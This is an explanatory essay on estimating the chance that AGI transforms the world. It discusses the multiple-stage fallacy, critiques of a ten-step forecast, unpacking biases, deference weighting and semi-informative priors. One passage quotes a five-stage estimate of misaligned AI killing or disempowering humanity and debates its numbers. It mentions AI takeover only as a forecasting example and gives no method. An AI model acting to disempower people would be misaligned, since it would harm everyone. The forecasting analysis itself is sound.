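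The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the errors come from how people judge the conditions. Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the method "a doomed methodology" and advises avoiding it altogether. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* points out that people use the same method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and that it works fairly well there. Kaufman also thought two failed or doubtful examples were too few to condemn it.

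### How well did the ten-step estimate survive its critics?

The critics thought that the probabilities of several steps weren't fully conditioned on the earlier steps. For the last step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a chance of depression of about 0.5 percent a year, or 10 percent over twenty years, and assumed that about half of such depressions would derail progress. But if the earlier steps have happened, AI is becoming cheap enough to do nearly all work. A critic argued that severe depressions should be rarer under those conditions, that investors would be especially reluctant to abandon AI, and that perhaps one depression in ten would stop it. Past financial crises have had little visible effect on patents or on the size of AI models.

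The critics also doubted the 46 percent estimate for chips and power, since very capable AI could help build the factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that an AGI can't help build the chips that developers need to train it, so they could assume help only from its predecessors, which they expected to speed up construction much less. This reply is fair for the first AGI but less convincing for the last few years before it, when by their own account AI would already be increasingly capable and useful.

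Another objection was that some steps are correlated, such as cheaper computing and larger chip production. Their reply is strong. They agreed that the steps are closely related, but said their 46 percent estimate already assumed success at the other steps and would have been far lower otherwise.

The derailment estimates raise a harder problem of timing. The first five steps have a combined chance of about 1 percent. If they all succeed by 2043, they probably do so just before the deadline, leaving little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. Yet the chain puts the chance of derailment at 62 percent. The reply was that wars and pandemics would do their damage before AGI arrives. That is consistent if the first five probabilities were estimated assuming no such disruptions; otherwise, the chain counts the same setbacks twice.

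The most important criticism is that the chain leaves out some routes to the outcome. A war over Taiwan might make governments spend more on AI, and one critic put the chance that it would speed up progress at perhaps 20 percent. The chain has a step for the harm a war could do but none for the benefits. Success in one area can also make up for failure in another, as when very efficient software makes up for a shortage of chips. Another critic compared the chain to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average by requiring every number to be above its own average. That method gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is one half.

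Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied making that mistake and asked which alternative paths they had missed. In the discussion, one of them described a possible path in which AI first becomes excellent at AI research and then uses that skill to learn physical jobs. Their best defence is that the same method gives 41 percent for 2100, so using ten steps doesn't always produce a tiny probability.

No single correction changes the result much. Removing all five derailments raises the total from 0.4 to about 1.1 percent, and treating the $25 target as certain instead raises it to 2.5 percent. Small errors in the same direction at every step matter far more. If every step were half as likely to fail, the total would be 12 percent, thirty times as high. A reader who thinks each number is somewhat pessimistic should therefore give the 0.4 percent very little weight, but can still learn from the list of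 obstacles.

The 41 percent estimate for 2100 also sets a minimum for P(TAI | AGI), because the chance that all ten steps succeed can't be higher than the chance that the other nine succeed given that the first does. So once researchers have the algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders must put the chance of the rest following by 2100 at 41 percent or more. The corresponding figure for 2043 is 0.7 percent, so most of their pessimism is about the 2043 deadline.

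A similar dispute has broken out over a shorter chain. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone in five stages, each conditional on the ones before:

- Somebody builds superintelligent agents: 90 percent.
- Ordinary training fails to align them: 30 percent.
- Better methods fail too: 30 percent.
- Nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss: 40 percent.
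- The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone: 80 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and answered that each probability explicitly assumed the earlier stages had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that stating this assumption isn't enough. If ordinary training has failed, then alignment is harder than the forecaster expected, and better methods are also more likely to fail. For example, raising the chance of failure from 30 to 50 percent at the third stage and from 40 to 60 percent at the fourth increases the result from 2.6 to 6.5 percent.

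Harms also objects to taking "the outside view on each step", which here means using a cautious general number whenever a step is hard to judge. Suppose a forecaster gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds reasonable for any one year. The forecaster ends up with a 63 percent chance of doom over the century. That total depends on how many years the forecaster listed and hardly at all on anything known about AI.

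### Why does the three-condition chain lean the other way?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply probabilities to get the chance that a transformation happens, while the forum post multiplies them to get the chance that it doesn't. The same habits that make Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's answer too low therefore make P(TAI | AGI) too high. For example, assigning moderate probabilities to all three conditions gives a low chance of no transformation, and so a high P(TAI | AGI).

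Adding routes has the same effect. If *u* is the chance of some fourth route, given that the first three fail, the formula becomes:

P(TAI | AGI) = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *u*)

The last factor is never greater than 1, so adding another route can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. A fourth route with a 5 percent chance raises the forum post's total from 43.3 percent to 46.1 percent. Ten such routes raise it to 66.1 percent, and almost anyone with some imagination could name ten. An enthusiast can therefore raise the estimate by adding routes as easily as a sceptic can lower it by adding necessary steps.

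But one of the three estimates can itself depend on a chain of required steps, which can make P(TAI | AGI) too low instead. For example, the five-stage estimate of doom would supply part of *c*. If the probabilities assigned to its stages are too low, *c* is too low and so is P(TAI | AGI).

A forecaster can check an estimate by guessing the chance of extraordinary growth directly, then comparing that guess with the product of the probabilities of each step the growth requires, given the earlier ones. The steps are cheap machines, enough robots, heavy investment and permission from governments. Four steps at 75 percent each give 32 percent, close to the forum post's 30 percent, while four at 90 percent give 66 percent. If the direct guess and the product are far apart, at least one needs more thought. Each step must be a real requirement, though, and a forecaster who believes that cheap machines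 would soon design the robots should put the robot step close to 100 percent.

### What number should "other unforeseen change" get?

People usually give too little probability to a vague category. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "Unpacking" a category by naming some of its members generally raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

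Doctors also judge a group of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the same description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them had to divide 100 percent between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". On average, they gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, that the first group should have counted under "none of the above". They gave these three and the remaining "none of the above" 69 percent in total, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

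Engineers face the same problem with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system could fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, found that people barely noticed when major branches were missing, and that experienced mechanics did little better than students. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) confirmed that when branches are removed, people don't move all of those branches' probability to "all other" causes.

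The forum post names catastrophe and growth and groups everything else as "unforeseen" change. This resembles the doctors' short list, so its 10 percent for unforeseen change may be too low for the reason these studies give. The problem affects *c* and *g* less because people can picture catastrophe and growth.

Naming more possibilities can also inflate the estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man who had just had a heart attack to 52 specialists and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying after discharge but within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the average answers added up to 164 percent. Similarly, someone who imagines eight dramatic political futures and gives each 5 percent will reach a total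 of 40 percent without having learned anything about any of them.

Unpacking a category doesn't always raise its judged probability, either. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it is that a girl who loves her stuffed animals hates some kinds of pet. Adding a typical example, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference, but adding an untypical one, such as horses, lowered the average judgment from 56 to 45, even though the question covered the same animals. A list of other trajectory changes that starts with a claim to distant galaxies might likewise make the whole category seem implausible.

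The best protection is to describe both sides in equal detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise. A forecaster who lists a lasting seizure of power, a permanent treaty and a population of digital minds should also list ways for life to go on roughly as before. Voters might keep control of automated armies, treaties might lapse after twenty years, or people might treat AI systems as they treat other software. The probabilities must then add up to 100 percent.

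The estimate should also include changes nobody has thought of. One rough method is to ask what share of comparable past changes a careful person would have listed in advance. If that share is half, and the named changes total 6 percent after removing overlaps, the unnamed changes should get another 6 percent. The result depends heavily on which past changes count as comparable. Printing and the fall in birth rates surprised people but weren't as large as industrialisation, so including them probably makes the estimate for unnamed changes too high.

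### When should a forecaster defer to other people?

The forum post gave other people's forecasts 80 percent of the weight in its estimates of dates. One commenter saw a tension between deferring so heavily on dates and hardly at all on P(TAI | AGI), where the post's estimate was far below what most people in the same community believed.

The author answered that the 43 percent was an inside-view estimate, and that deference to other people's opinions came later, in the averaging. Someone who disagrees with most people can still give the majority's opinion four times the weight of their own in that average.

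This is a good answer, but it doesn't include the overall P(TAI | AGI). If the same weights apply and other people's figure is 90 percent, the overall figure is 0.2 × 43.3 + 0.8 × 90, or about 81 percent. That is the appropriate starting point for anyone who wants to use the post's reasoning and defer to other people as much as the post does.

The result depends heavily on whom one defers to. The author admitted that the outside view came almost entirely from one community, but would have been surprised to learn of really good sources outside it. If economists supplied half of the outside weight, at the 21 percent their growth forecasts imply, the same calculation would give 53 percent instead of 81. The commenter also complained that giving fixed shares to people who expect TAI soon and people who expect it late just includes whatever opinions happen to be around. It would be better to choose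 people who seem well informed and whose reasoning one can't fault, even where they disagree.

Several opinions may also come from a single source. Ten people who took their view of growth from the same report shouldn't get ten times the weight of someone who worked it out independently. Estimates also need to answer the same question before they are averaged. The average of an economist's figure for AI that does most tasks and an AI researcher's figure for HLMI isn't a meaningful estimate for either kind of AI.

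When two people do mean the same thing, it is better to average their final answers than their estimates of each condition, because each person's later estimates only make sense together with that person's earlier ones. If the weak and strong columns of the first table were two experts' opinions about the same machine, their estimates would imply 16 and 90 percent chances of a transformation, which average to 53 percent. Averaging their estimates of each condition and then multiplying gives 62 percent, which mixes one expert's view of catastrophe with the other's view of growth.

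### Where can a starting number come from?

A prior is a probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Tom Davidson developed semi-informative priors for Open Philanthropy to forecast the date of AGI. The method is a way to choose a prior when there is little evidence.

Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers put in and that they haven't yet built AGI. The classic way to handle such a record is Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

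(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

By the end of 2019, researchers had tried for 64 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. But before any trials the rule gives 1/2, which absurdly implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year.

Davidson therefore replaces the 1/2 with a first-trial probability taken from similar cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious field of science is trying to build. If that probability is 1/X, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is, in a simple version:

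1 / (X + *n*)

With X at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4 percent. Counting trials by the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, instead of by years, raises the chance by a factor of 2 to 4. Davidson's central figure was 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent. The first-trial probability affected the result more than any other choice. These figures predate the recent surge in AI. They concern when AGI arrives, so they can't be used for P(TAI | AGI).

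The same approach can still give a starting probability that AGI would bring a transition of the required size. Suppose 20 past technologies were roughly as important as electricity, and two of them, farming and steam power, brought such a transition. Laplace's rule then gives 3/22, or 14 percent. Someone who thinks none of the 20 is similar enough to AGI has no trials to count, so the rule gives 50 percent, which reflects only the lack of evidence.

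A forecaster who knows nothing and gives every outcome an equal probability can still reach different numbers, depending on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is transformation and no transformation, the probability of transformation is 50 percent. If the list is catastrophe, boom, other change and none of these, it is 75 percent, because the first three all count as transformation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the same point with a weighted die, where the starting guess can be 9 or 91 percent depending on the list.

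A starting probability is useful mainly because it shows how strong the later arguments need to be. Odds of 3 to 19 equal a 14 percent chance. AGI could take over most human work, which no earlier technology could do. A forecaster might judge this ability ten times as likely in a technology that transforms the world as in one that doesn't, which would raise the odds to 30 to 19, or 61 percent. A factor of three would give 32 percent. Debating the factor is more productive than debating whether 14 percent was the right starting point.

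### A procedure for setting the number

1. Fix the definitions and the period. "Transformation within fifty years of the first weak AGI" is a question that two people can answer in the same sense. "Will AGI be transformative?" isn't.
2. Split AGI by strength. Weak AGI will probably come first even in worlds that later have HLMI, so the split should depend on the strongest AGI anyone builds early enough in the period to have an effect.
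3. For each strength, estimate catastrophe, then growth in the worlds without a catastrophe, then other changes in the worlds with neither. Before each estimate, ask why the earlier events didn't happen.
4. Multiply within each strength, and only then average the results, weighted by how likely each strength is.
5. Change one input at a time to see which ones matter.
6. Compare the result with other people's answers to the same question, and decide how much weight they deserve.

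For the fifth step, the table changes the estimates from the worked example, which started with equal chances of weak and strong AGI.

| Change | P(TAI given AGI) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| Chance that AGI is strong: 25% instead of 50% | 34.8% |
| Chance that AGI is strong: 75% instead of 50% | 71.9% |
| Growth under strong AGI: 50% instead of 80% | 46.1% |
| Growth under weak AGI: 30% instead of 10% | 62.6% |
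| Catastrophe under strong AGI: 5% instead of 20% | 52.4% |
| Other change under strong AGI: 10% instead of 40% | 50.9% |

The strength of the AGI matters most. Cutting the chance of catastrophe under strong AGI by three quarters hardly changes the overall probability of a transformation, because most scenarios that avoid catastrophe have an economic boom instead. The growth estimate for weak AGI also matters, because growth is the only likely source of transformation under weak AGI. A forecaster with similar numbers should work on how capable AGI will be and how weak AGI would affect the economy before refining the odds of catastrophe.

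The comparison in the sixth step works best one row at a time. If two people disagree by 30 points about P(TAI | AGI) but have nearly the same numbers within each column, they disagree about how strong AGI will be. If they agree about its strength but differ over growth under HLMI, they can look at robots, weak links and regulation. When someone changes an estimate, it helps to record whether they did so because of a better argument about one of these or because many people disagreed with them. Without that record, the next person to average everyone's forecasts will count the same opinion again.
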